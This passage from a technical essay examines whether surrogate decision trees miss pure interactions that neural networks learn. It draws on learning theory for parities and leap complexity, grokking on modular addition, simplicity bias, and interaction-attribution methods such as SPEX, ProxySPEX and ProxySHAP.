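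Zilke and colleagues also trained two networks on planted rules, and the greedy tree did well on one of them. The rule for that network gives a positive output if $x_1=x_2$, if $x_1>x_2$ and $x_3>0.4$, or if $x_5>0.8$. The network learned it with 99% accuracy, and the tree fitted to the network's outputs was simpler and more faithful than DeepRED's rules. The greedy search had a useful first cut because the second condition gives $x_1$ a strong effect of its own, even though the condition $x_1=x_2$ resembles an XOR. Under the planted rule, the share of positive outputs rises from 36% to 55% to 74% as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1.

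A sharper test would be to train a network on the XOR of two features among 20 or 100, then compare a CART surrogate with an optimal tree of the same depth. None of the experiments above does this. If the network computed XOR exactly, the earlier calculation would already give the result. With 20 balanced features and four levels, the expected $R^2$ would be 0.28 for CART and 1 for an optimal tree.

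However, a trained network may only approximate XOR, and its errors could give $x_1$ or $x_2$ a slight marginal effect. With 100 irrelevant features and 100,000 queries, CART would find an effect that explains 0.1% of the variance, unless the tree reached its depth limit by splitting on features with stronger effects.

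## Whether networks learn pure interactions in training

A surrogate tree can miss a pure interaction only if the network has learned it. Zilke and colleagues set the weights of their parity network by hand, so their test doesn't show whether training would produce such a network. If training fails to find pure interactions, as greedy splitting does, a tree that leaves them out describes the network correctly.

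Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. Like each split in CART, each step of SGD is based on immediate improvement, so SGD could plausibly get stuck on the same functions.

### Where networks and greedy trees get stuck together

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied very wide networks with two layers. The output is

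$$\hat f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

Each of the $N$ hidden units applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of the features and multiplies the result by an output weight $a_j$. The $d$ features are binary, balanced and independent, and the target depends on only a few of them. Training uses each example once and stops after a number of steps proportional to $d$.

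Under these conditions, a network, like a greedy tree, can learn a target function only if the function has the merged-staircase property. Otherwise, the error stays above some positive constant, whatever the learning rates and regularisation. The network can learn functions with the property for almost every choice of coefficients on their terms.

The rare exceptions differ between the network and CART. Abbe and colleagues give the example $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$, which stays the same if $x_1$ swaps places with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$. Because of this symmetry, the network always gives $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ equal weight, although only the first is in the target. CART breaks the tie between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and then finds the whole function.

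The shared weakness comes from how the weights start. While the network's output is still close to zero, SGD changes a hidden unit's weight on feature $i$ at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=a\,\mathbb E\!\left[f(x)\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\right]$$

where $f$ is the target and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function. Initial weights are typically of the order $1/\sqrt d$, so with many features they are almost zero.

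If the target is $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ and all the weights start at exactly zero, $w_1$ grows because its rate is $a\sigma'(0)$. The rate for $w_2$ is the average of $(x_1x_2+x_1x_3)\,\sigma'(w_1x_1)$. The slope $\sigma'(w_1x_1)$ depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ average to zero at each value of $x_1$, so the rate is zero, and the same holds for $w_3$. Neither weight can start to grow until the other has, just as neither feature is useful to CART until it has cut on the other.

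Adding the term $x_1x_2$ to the target removes the deadlock. Once $w_1$ has grown, the rate of change of $w_2$ includes the average of $x_1\sigma'(w_1x_1)$, which is generally not zero. Once $w_2$ has grown, $w_3$ can grow too. Without the extra term, training stays at a saddle point, where the error is flat to a first approximation but would fall if several weights moved together.

### How networks escape

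Real initial weights are small but not zero, and this is enough to escape. For the target $x_1x_2$ and a smooth activation function, the rates near the starting point are approximately

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}\approx a\,\sigma''(0)\,w_2,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}\approx a\,\sigma''(0)\,w_1$$

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. The sum $w_1+w_2$ therefore grows exponentially if $a\sigma''(0)$ is positive, and the difference $w_1-w_2$ does if it is negative. Growing from $1/\sqrt d$ to a useful size takes time proportional to $\log d$. The 2022 theorem keeps the training time fixed as $d$ grows, so in its setting training ends before the weights reach that size.

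Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary SGD escapes if it runs slightly longer. The network uses ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and both layers train at once. It learns XOR of two features from about $d$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kernel methods, which combine a fixed set of features, need about $d^2$.

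The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the network's output is so small that the units evolve almost independently, and in some of them the weights on the two relevant features grow exponentially. For the target $-x_1x_2$, units with positive output weights come to respond to $x_1-x_2$ or its negative, and units with negative output weights come to respond to $x_1+x_2$ or its negative. In the second phase, the output weights of these units also grow, which makes their other weights grow faster, until these units dominate the network. The sum of the four kinds of unit is proportional to $|x_1-x_2|-|x_1+x_2|$, which equals $-2x_1x_2$.

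For XOR, the negative and positive results for networks differ only by logarithmic factors in the number of examples. The number of examples a greedy tree needs grows exponentially with $d$.

Larger parities are harder for networks as well. The average gradient on each relevant weight is now a product of the other $k-1$ weights, so it starts at about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. Detecting an average that small against noise takes about $d^{k-1}$ examples. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a network can learn a parity of $k$ features from about this many examples, with a number of hidden units that depends only on $k$. This essentially matches a known lower bound for algorithms that learn from noisy averages over the data, as SGD roughly does.

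Kou and colleagues tailor their setup to the parity problem more than Glasgow does. Their activation function is $z^k$, so the designer must know the size of the parity in advance. The output weights stay fixed, and training uses only the sign of each gradient and ignores gradients below a threshold. For $k=2$, the ideal network computes $2(x_1+x_2)^2-2(x_1-x_2)^2=8x_1x_2$. Glasgow's training is much closer to standard practice, but Kou and colleagues note that its guarantee requires $d$ to be exponentially large in a power of one over the permitted error. We can infer little from either theorem about a network with 30 inputs.

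### Parity in experiments

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on parities of two, three or four features out of 10, 20 or 30. The experiments combined 15 kinds of network, including ReLU networks with 10 hidden units, with various batch sizes, error measures and distributions of starting weights. Every combination solved every parity within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs, for at least one of four learning rates. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also succeeded, but they needed batches of at least 16 examples.

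In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. Barak and colleagues conclude that long before accuracy improves, SGD steadily amplifies a slight difference between the gradients of relevant and irrelevant features. They also found evidence against the alternative explanation that SGD searches blindly until it succeeds by luck. A blind search would be most likely to finish in its earliest steps, yet none of a million runs finished unusually early. Runs with the same starting weights also took similar times, even when they trained on different examples.

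Most real tasks also have features with marginal effects, which a network can learn early in training. Its accuracy may then be well above chance, and look good enough for deployment, while it is still on the plateau for a pure interaction. A surrogate tree that omits the interaction at this point describes the network correctly, but both miss an interaction that exists in the world.

A network's accuracy can stay near chance for longer than a normal training run before it learns a pure interaction. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a small transformer on the parity of nine out of 18 features, using 80,000 examples. Its accuracy on new inputs was 50.1% after 10,000 steps and reached 100% with 100,000 steps.

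### The leap-complexity conjecture

A year after the merged-staircase paper, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed a general measure of how hard a function is to learn. Put the terms of its Fourier expansion in the best possible order and count how many new features each term adds. The largest count is the function's leap:

$$\operatorname{Leap}(f)=\min_{\text{orders}}\;\max_i\;\left|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\right|$$

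A function has the merged-staircase property when its leap is 1. XOR and $x_1+x_2x_3$ both have leap 2. A parity of $k$ features has leap $k$, but adding intermediate terms can lower the leap. For example, adding $x_1x_2$ to $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ lowers it from 4 to 2.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD on a fully connected network, with a fresh example at each step, needs about $d^{\max(\text{Leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps to learn a function, ignoring logarithmic factors and a negligible set of functions. They expect training to move from one saddle point to the next. The network would first fit the terms with the fewest features. The loss would then plateau until the network picked up the next group of features and fit their terms, and the process would repeat.

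One of their experiments shows this sequence in a network with 300 hidden units and 100 input features. The target was the sum of four terms, which were $x_1$ and the products of the first five, nine and 14 features. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each. CART would split on $x_1$, after which no single split would improve the fit, so a small surrogate tree of the trained network would have an $R^2$ of about 0.25.

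The conjecture appears to be open as of late 2026. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for a class of functions of normally distributed features, with the two layers trained one after the other using modified gradient steps. For binary features, results by Glasgow and by Kou and colleagues confirm the upper bound for parities. The lower bound relies on theorems about a broader model of computation, and Tan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether those theorems cover this kind of training.

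Recent papers use leap as an accepted tool. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that even the sum of two ReLU units has leap 2 on normally distributed inputs. The direction midway between the two units gives a signal from the start, and the network learns the direction that separates them later because its signal is weaker. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) places functions of bounded leap within a wider family of hierarchical functions.

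In practice, training usually uses each example many times, which the conjecture does not cover. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) argues that reusing the same batch avoids the limits that leap sets for one-pass training. Abbe and colleagues expect training that reuses examples to need fewer of them, about $d^{\max(\text{Leap}/2,\,1)}$.

### The gap between the two learners

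If the conjecture is right, the number of examples each learner needs grows as follows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the network's columns.

| Leap of the function | Greedy tree | Two-layer network | Network, with $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\log d$ | $d$ | 100 |
| 2 | exponential in $d$ | $d$ | 100 |
| 3 | exponential in $d$ | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| 5 | exponential in $d$ | $d^4$ | 100 million |
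| 10 | exponential in $d$ | $d^9$ | $10^{18}$ |

When a function has a leap of 1, the network and the tree both learn it, and the tree needs fewer examples. At a leap of 10, neither learns it, so the network contains no such interaction for the surrogate to miss. A surrogate can fail at intermediate leaps, where the network can learn the function but the tree cannot reproduce it. With 100 features and realistic amounts of data, these are mostly leaps of about two to four.

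A network can also learn an interaction from data in which it is not pure. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently when the inputs are suitably unbalanced. If someone later fits a surrogate tree to such a network's outputs on balanced random inputs, the interaction becomes pure, and the tree can miss it even though the network learned it easily.

### Addition modulo 113

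XOR is addition modulo 2, which means the remainder when the sum of two binary digits is divided by 2. The best-studied case of a network that has learned a pure interaction is addition with a larger modulus. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute $(a+b) \bmod 113$, where $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

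If $b$ is equally likely to take any value, knowing $a$ gives no information about the answer. For $a=5$, the answers run through 5, 6, …, 112, 0, …, 4 as $b$ goes from 0 to 112, so each occurs exactly once, and the same is true for every other value of $a$. Wherever CART splits on $a$, all 113 answers remain equally common on both sides. By symmetry, the same holds for splits on $b$, so no first split has any gain.

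An exact tree also needs $113^2=12{,}769$ leaves, one for each pair of inputs. A leaf contains every combination of some set of values of $a$ with some set of values of $b$. If it contained two values of $a$, pairing each with the same $b$ would give two different answers, and the same holds for two values of $b$.

Searching over whole trees instead of choosing splits greedily would not help much with modular addition. A leaf with $m$ values of $a$ and $n$ values of $b$ contains any one answer at most $\min(m,n)$ times, because each $a$ needs a different $b$ to produce it. Summing over leaves shows that a tree with $L$ leaves can be right on at most $\sqrt L/113$ of all pairs, which is 3.5% for 16 leaves. XOR, by contrast, has a perfect tree with four leaves that the greedy search fails to find. For modular addition, the analyst could at least see from the very low fidelity that the tree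 is a poor surrogate.

The network fitted its training pairs quickly, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training set, when it rose to almost 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of late generalisation, called grokking, in 2022 on several small algorithmic tasks.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network gets its answers. It places each number on a circle by computing $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. It then multiplies these values together, using the identity

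$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and its counterpart for the sine. Each possible answer $c$ gets a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. The network does this at five frequencies and adds the scores, so that the peaks reinforce each other only at the right answer.

These formulas account for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The scores had just 20 sizeable Fourier components, each the product of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$. Each wave averages to zero over a full circle, so none of these products gives $a$ or $b$ a marginal effect. The trained network, and not only the task, is therefore very nearly a pure interaction.

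The same analysis changed how researchers understand grokking. Nanda and colleagues distinguish three phases: the network memorises the training pairs, gradually builds the circular algorithm, and then removes what it memorised. Accuracy on new pairs jumps only in the last phase, after the algorithm has formed. Grokking did not occur without regularisation, which penalises large weights.

Later work examined how general this solution is. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for 113 elements and extended the analysis to other group operations. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that transformers perform modular addition with one of two algorithms, which the team named "Clock" and "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) continues the search for a single account of what these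 networks learn.

### The preference for simple functions

Parity and modular addition have no simpler patterns for a network to learn. When a task does have simpler patterns, networks tend to learn those first and sometimes stop there. This simplicity bias reduces the number of pure interactions that a surrogate could miss. Paren cites a 2019 finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks begin with a nearly linear function and add complexity as training continues.

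A common measure of complexity for functions of binary features is sensitivity, the number of features whose flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs. It is 1 for AND of two features and 2 for XOR. For a parity of $k$ features it is $k$, the maximum. When the outputs are +1 and −1, sensitivity equals $\sum_S |S|\,c_S^2$, the average number of features in the function's Fourier terms, weighted by the variance each term explains. A preference for low sensitivity therefore favors effects that involve few features.

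Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, cite several studies showing that transformers have this preference more strongly than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. They tested its effect when each binary feature in the training inputs had some chance of being flipped, but the label came from the correct inputs. Transformers still learned a parity of four features out of 20 in some runs, and more often than LSTMs did. Transformers typically failed to learn randomly chosen functions of a few features, even though their predictions on equally noisy data were close to the best possible.

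Parity is more sensitive than a typical random function of the same features, so a preference for low sensitivity cannot explain this difference alone. The noise also matters because it shrinks larger interactions more. If each feature flips with probability 0.1, the average label at a given noisy input keeps 80% of each single-feature effect, 64% of each two-way interaction and only 33% of each five-way interaction. For a function with terms of several sizes, the best prediction from noisy inputs is often a simpler function than the true one, and a transformer readily learns that simpler function instead. A parity has only one term, so shrinking it does not change which label is more likely.

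Paren tested directly whether simple effects keep networks from learning complex ones. Each input had six blocks of binary features, and each block's signal was the parity of half its features. Five of the signals agreed with the label only 60% of the time. The sixth predicted the label perfectly but could involve up to seven features.

With 8,000 training examples, both the transformer and a plain fully connected network fitted the training data almost perfectly. When the weak signals were parities of two or three features, neither network learned to use the perfect signal once it involved five or more features. With single-feature weak signals, both failed only once the perfect signal involved seven. This makes it doubtful that the simple effects were the main obstacle. Single-feature signals also came in smaller blocks, so those networks had fewer irrelevant features.

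Unlimited fresh examples improved the fully connected network, but the transformer often did worse and never learned the most complex perfect signals. Paren attributes this to the transformer's stronger simplicity bias. The comparison is somewhat confounded, because the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate and more regularisation. Still, it suggests that a transformer may contain fewer large pure interactions for a surrogate to miss than a fully connected network trained on the same data.

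### XORs of internal features

In early 2024, Sam Marks reported that language models seem to represent XORs of many pairs of features, including pairs whose XOR has no obvious use. A linear probe on the model's activations could detect whether exactly one of two properties held for a text. Some people take this as evidence that language models contain many pure interactions.

The properties in question are internal features, which the model computes from many words of its input. A surrogate tree splits on inputs, and an XOR of internal features is not necessarily a pure interaction of inputs. Suppose one internal feature is the AND of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and another is the AND of $x_3$ and $x_4$, with all four inputs balanced and independent. Their XOR equals 1 half the time when $x_1=+1$ but only a quarter of the time when $x_1=-1$. Every input has a marginal effect, so CART can make its first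 split on any of them.

Conversely, when a network computes XOR by subtracting an internal AND feature from an internal OR feature, the output is a pure interaction of the inputs even though the two features don't interact. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain the XOR, and the model's output may not depend on it. Finding out which interactions a surrogate of a language model would miss requires changing the inputs and measuring the output.

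## Interactions measured in trained language and vision models

Researchers can find out which interactions a trained model relies on by hiding parts of an input at random and recording how the output changes. In the experiments where they checked whether the large interactions were pure, hardly any were. This is the strongest evidence that greedy trees' tendency to miss pure interactions may matter little in practice. But hiding parts of an input can also make a pure interaction look like an ordinary one, which weakens this evidence about surrogate trees.

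### Masking parts of one input

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" leaves "Her acting fails to impress", and a language model's sentiment score drops from positive to negative.

Let $z_i=+1$ when word $i$ is visible and $z_i=-1$ when the mask hides it. The score for this sentence is a function of the $z_i$, and its Fourier expansion has one weight $c_S$ for each set of words $S$. If the mask hides each word with probability ½, the $z_i$ are balanced and independent, as the sharpest theorems about CART assume.

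A perfect double negative would be XOR, because hiding either word would flip the sentiment and hiding both would flip it back. The model does not seem to treat "never" and "fails" as a pure XOR. Methods that score one word at a time give both words positive scores, which suggests that each word also has an effect of its own.

A text of 100 words has about 79 million sets of up to five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few sets have large weights and finds those as follows:

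1. Run the model on a structured family of masks that yields sums of weights, with each sum covering a different group of sets. Since few weights are large, most groups contain at most one large weight.
2. Repeat the runs with certain words switched from visible to hidden or back. The weight $c_S$ changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of words in $S$, so the pattern of sign changes over many switches identifies $S$. An error-correcting code determines which words to switch, so that the small weights in a group do not garble the pattern.
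3. Subtract the weights found so far from the sums and decode again, until no more turn up.

No step in SPEX depends on whether smaller subsets of $S$ have their own weights, so it should find an XOR of two words as easily as an AND. Its main restriction is size, because Kang and colleagues configured the code for sets of up to about five features.

The table compares SPEX with simpler approximations, giving the average $R^2$ of each on randomly masked inputs. DistilBERT (a small language model from 2019) scored film reviews for sentiment, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from two datasets.

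| Task | Features | Single-feature terms | With all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Questions on several articles (HotpotQA) | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Interactions account for a modest share of the variation in sentiment scores but for most of it in question answering.

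### How often large interactions are hierarchical

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked whether the subsets of a large interaction also have large weights. They took 20 samples from two tasks. In one, DistilBERT scored the sentiment of reviews of 256 to 512 words. In the other, CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, matched images to captions, with 60 to 85 image patches and words as features. The researchers ran SPEX until its approximation had an $R^2$ above 0.9, then ranked the terms by the size of their weights.

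Their main measure is the direct subset rate. Let $\mathcal F_k$ be the $k$ sets with the largest weights. For each set, remove one feature at a time and count how often the smaller set is also in $\mathcal F_k$:

$$\mathrm{DSR}(k)=\frac1k\sum_{S\in\mathcal F_k}\frac{\left|\{i\in S:\;S\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F_k\}\right|}{|S|}$$

Suppose the four largest terms are the constant, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. The constant scores 1 by convention. Each single feature also scores 1, because removing it leaves the constant. The pair $\{1,3\}$ scores ½, because $\{1\}$ is on the list but $\{3\}$ is not. The rate is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8.

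Butler and colleagues add two measures. The staircase rate is the share of sets that can be built one feature at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. The strong hierarchy rate is the share of sets whose subsets are all on the list.

| Four largest terms | Direct subset rate | Staircase rate | Strong hierarchy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ | 7/8 | 1 | 3/4 |
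| constant, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{3,4\}$ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

On both tasks, the direct subset rate was above 80% for every $k$ tested, and the staircase rate was nearly 100%. The strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as $k$ grew. SPEX uses no trees and does not assume a hierarchy, so the high rates do not come from fitting trees.

For greedy trees, the staircase rate is the most informative of the three. If it is exactly 100%, the function made up of the $k$ largest terms has the merged-staircase property, so CART can in principle reach every term. The direct subset rate is less demanding because the constant and the single features always score 100%. In the second row of the table, the rate is 75% even though the only interaction, $\{3,4\}$, is pure. If the constant and single features make up half the terms on a list, a rate of 80% means that the interactions average only 60%.

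Statisticians have long expected interactions to come with single-feature effects. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) traces one reason to McCullagh and Nelder. If the effect of $x_1$ is proportional to $x_2$, shifting the zero point of $x_2$ gives $x_1$ an effect of its own, so whether that effect is exactly zero depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Another reason, from Cox, is that features with large effects of their own are more likely to have significant interactions.

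Masking adds a further reason. Many tasks need several pieces of information at once, and hiding any of them spoils the answer. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, human annotators had marked three as necessary for the answer, and SPEX identified those three as the strongest three-way interaction. A model that answers only when all of $s$ pieces are visible computes an AND, which expands to

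$$\prod_{i=1}^{s}\frac{1+z_i}{2}=\frac{1}{2^s}\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,s\}}\;\prod_{i\in S}z_i$$

Every subset has the same weight, so an AND is fully hierarchical. For a pure interaction, hiding a second piece would have to reverse the effect of hiding the first, which is probably unusual outside double negatives.

### What a high rate can hide

The rates depend on which terms are on the list, not on their relative sizes. If we add a constant and a small effect of $0.05x_1$ to the earlier example, $x_1x_2+0.4x_3+0.3x_4+0.2x_5+0.1x_6$, all seven terms count towards the staircase rate, which is then 100%. A greedy tree with four levels still misses $x_1x_2$, which accounts for most of the variance. So an interaction that counts as hierarchical can be nearly pure.

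An interaction is also more likely to count as hierarchical when the list is long. A captioned image in the CLIP test has at most 85 features, and once a list includes all of them as single-feature terms, every pair on it is automatically hierarchical. High rates are therefore stronger evidence when the lists are short.

The choice of tasks may also favour hierarchy. Butler and colleagues measured the rates on sentiment and captions, not on the question-answering tasks that rely most on interactions. The rates require a good SPEX approximation, and on DROP, a question-answering dataset, SPEX reached an average $R^2$ of only 0.48 to 0.67, depending on text length. Even an $R^2$ of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, and some of that could come from interactions of more than five features, which SPEX is not set up to find.

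Random masks also test a model under unusual conditions, because they nearly always leave between 124 and 176 words of a 300-word review visible. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measured how strongly pairs of features interact depending on how many other features are present. Across many architectures and tasks, the interactions were strong when few or nearly all of the other features were present and weak in between. The hierarchy rates therefore come from the range where interactions tend to be weakest, and they provide little evidence about interactions that appear only when the text is almost complete.

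### How masking can turn XOR into AND

A surrogate tree describes a model over its whole input space, whereas masking varies a single input. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about pure interactions.

Suppose that a network computes $x_1x_2$ for two balanced, independent features with values +1 and −1, and that the input to explain is (+1, +1). A common way to mask a feature in a table of data is to replace its value with values from other rows and average the outputs. With both features visible, the output is 1. With either one hidden, the outputs average to zero, because the hidden feature is equally often +1 and −1. The masked output is therefore 1 if both features are visible and 0 otherwise:

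$$\tfrac14+\tfrac14z_1+\tfrac14z_2+\tfrac14z_1z_2$$

This is an AND, with all three hierarchy rates at 100%. A tree's first split removes a third of the variance if it is on whether $x_1$ is visible, but none if it is on the value of $x_1$. A parity of any size likewise becomes an AND of the same size.

The result depends on the type of mask. If the mask always substitutes −1 for a hidden feature, the masked output is $z_1z_2$ and the interaction stays pure. A text mask token is probably more like averaging than substitution, since it removes a word without replacing it with its opposite.

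A network that computes only pure interactions of its input values can therefore still have high hierarchy rates under masking. These rates are more relevant to surrogates that split on whether a word or image patch is present, and even then only near the inputs that the researchers masked.

### Fitting trees to masked outputs

Butler and colleagues used the hierarchy they had found to make the search cheaper. Their method, ProxySPEX, fits boosted trees to a model's outputs on masked versions of one input and reads the interactions off the trees. Such an ensemble is a tree proxy. Unlike a surrogate tree, it is not meant for people to read. The method has four steps:

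1. Draw random masks that keep each feature with probability ½, and run the model on each masked input. For $n$ features, the largest experiments used $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or 3,072 for 64 features.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from the mask. Cross-validation chooses the settings, including the number of trees, which ranges from 500 to 5,000.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier weights.
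4. Keep only the largest weights, and re-estimate them by regression if this improves the fit. About 200 weights were enough on the sentiment and caption tasks.

The conversion in step 3 is exact and works upwards from the leaves. A leaf is a constant. At a node that splits on feature $i$, let $g$ be the expansion of the branch where the feature is visible and $h$ the expansion of the other branch. The expansion at the node is

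$$\frac{g+h}{2}+z_i\,\frac{g-h}{2}$$

For example, a tree might predict 0 if word 1 is hidden and otherwise split on word 2, predicting 1 if word 2 is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The lower node gives $g=\tfrac12+\tfrac12z_2$, and the branch where word 1 is hidden gives $h=0$. The root then gives $\tfrac14+\tfrac14z_1+\tfrac14z_2+\tfrac14z_1z_2$, which is the expansion of AND. The expansion of the ensemble is the sum of its trees' expansions.

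ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for the same fidelity. It also predicted masked outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear model on average across four datasets, including two on which larger Llama models answered questions. This is indirect evidence of hierarchical interactions in those models, since boosted trees could not easily have improved on a linear model if all the interactions had been pure. Pure interactions could still account for some of the variance that the trees left unexplained.

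Butler and colleagues also tested a function without a hierarchy. They drew ten random sets of five features each and built the function from the ten five-way products, with random weights and no smaller terms. Boosted trees approximated it poorly. For comparison, the team built a second function from ten random sets and all their subsets, again with random weights. Boosted trees learned this function much better than random forests, neural networks or a linear model did.

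Single-feature effects make up only a small part of the second function. If the ten sets do not overlap, the function has 310 terms apart from the constant, and the 50 single-feature terms account for about 16% of the variance on average. That was enough for the trees to find the other terms, which is consistent with the theorem that greedy splitting can learn staircase functions.

This success does not necessarily carry over to a readable surrogate. A boosted ensemble can assign a different group of trees to each group of interacting features, but a single tree with 16 leaves can output only 16 different predictions, so it cannot represent 200 independent weights, hierarchical or not.

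Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) build on ProxySPEX in *SurrogateSHAP*, where they fit boosted trees to estimate how much each contributor of training images adds to a text-to-image model. They warn that keeping only the largest weights can make ProxySPEX less faithful when higher-order interactions matter, so they compute their scores from the complete ensemble. This avoids the loss in step 4, but it cannot recover an interaction that the trees never learned.

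### When a tree proxy reports exactly zero

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) developed ProxySHAP, which computes interaction scores from a tree proxy without the Fourier step. Each score averages a feature group's joint effect over different choices of which other features are visible. Banzhaf scores weight these choices equally, whereas the weights in Shapley scores depend on the number of visible features. For a pair, the Banzhaf score is four times the Fourier weight.

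Each leaf of a tree contributes its prediction to the masks that satisfy all the tests on its path. Thies and colleagues show that the score of a group $S$ is

$$\phi_S=\sum_{j:\;S\subseteq P_j} v_j\,\lambda_j$$

where $v_j$ is the prediction of leaf $j$, $P_j$ is the set of features tested on its path and $\lambda_j$ is a known factor. The sum covers only leaves whose path tests every feature in $S$. If two features never share a path, their score is exactly zero. This gives a precise form to part of the rule that Hall and H2O.ai use for reading interactions off a surrogate tree: features that are never above or below one another do not interact in the tree.

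When there are many features, nearly all pairs must score zero. A full tree with six levels has 258 pairs of tests that share a path, so the default ensemble of 100 such trees can give non-zero scores to at most 25,800 pairs of features. The largest dataset in the experiments has 1,776 features and almost 1.6 million pairs, so at least 98% of them score zero. Most of these zeros are probably correct, but one cannot tell from the trees alone whether a pair does not interact or the greedy search missed it.

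### Correcting what the trees missed

ProxySHAP can add a correction for the second case. Interaction scores are additive, so the scores of the model $f$ are the scores of the tree proxy $g$ plus the scores of the residual $f-g$:

$$\phi_S(f)=\phi_S(g)+\phi_S(f-g)$$

The method computes the first part exactly and estimates the second from the masks it has already used. With random half-masks and Banzhaf scores, the estimate for a group $S$ of $s$ features is $2^s$ times the average, over those masks, of the residual times $\prod_{i\in S}z_i$. If the trees missed the product $z_1z_2$ entirely, it remains in the residual, and this average recovers it even when neither feature has a marginal effect.

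The drawback is that the factor $2^s$ also multiplies the sampling error, so each feature added to the group roughly quadruples the variance. For Shapley scores, Thies and colleagues sample masks so that every number of visible features is equally likely. They prove that with $n$ features and $m$ masks, the variance for groups of two or more can then grow like $n^{s-1}/m$. Three-way interactions therefore need far more than 900 masks with 30 features, and far more than 10,000 with 100.

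Thies and colleagues tested the correction on 32 tabular datasets. For pairwise Shapley scores, it reduced the error on datasets with up to 90 features when there were enough masks. For pairwise Banzhaf scores, it stopped helping at about 35 features with 35,000 masks. For three-way interactions, it increased the error on datasets with more than 30 features, even with many masks. They therefore recommend it mainly for datasets with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masks is much larger than $n^{s-1}$.

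Following this advice minimises the average error over all interactions. The correction adds noise to every score, including the many that were correctly zero, and recovering a few interactions may not make up for that. Someone who only wants to know whether the trees missed one very large pairwise interaction might accept the noise.

Reusing the masks also has a drawback. A proxy flexible enough to fit every sampled mask exactly would leave no residual to correct, even if it predicted new masks badly. In the experiments, however, reusing all the masks worked better than reserving some for the correction.

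### What the 54-dataset benchmark tests

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with earlier methods on 54 datasets of tables, text, images and molecules. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by orders of magnitude. A regression method that fits interaction terms directly sometimes estimated pairwise interactions more accurately when there were about 30 features and many masks.

These results may overstate how well greedy trees capture interactions, because in 24 of the 54 datasets the model to explain was itself a boosted tree ensemble. A greedy search built those ensembles, so they are unlikely to contain many pure interactions. The 24 datasets include every tabular dataset with more than 25 features, and greedy search is most likely to fail when there are many features. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that such models may favour a tree proxy, and note that ProxySHAP kept its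 advantage on other kinds of model.

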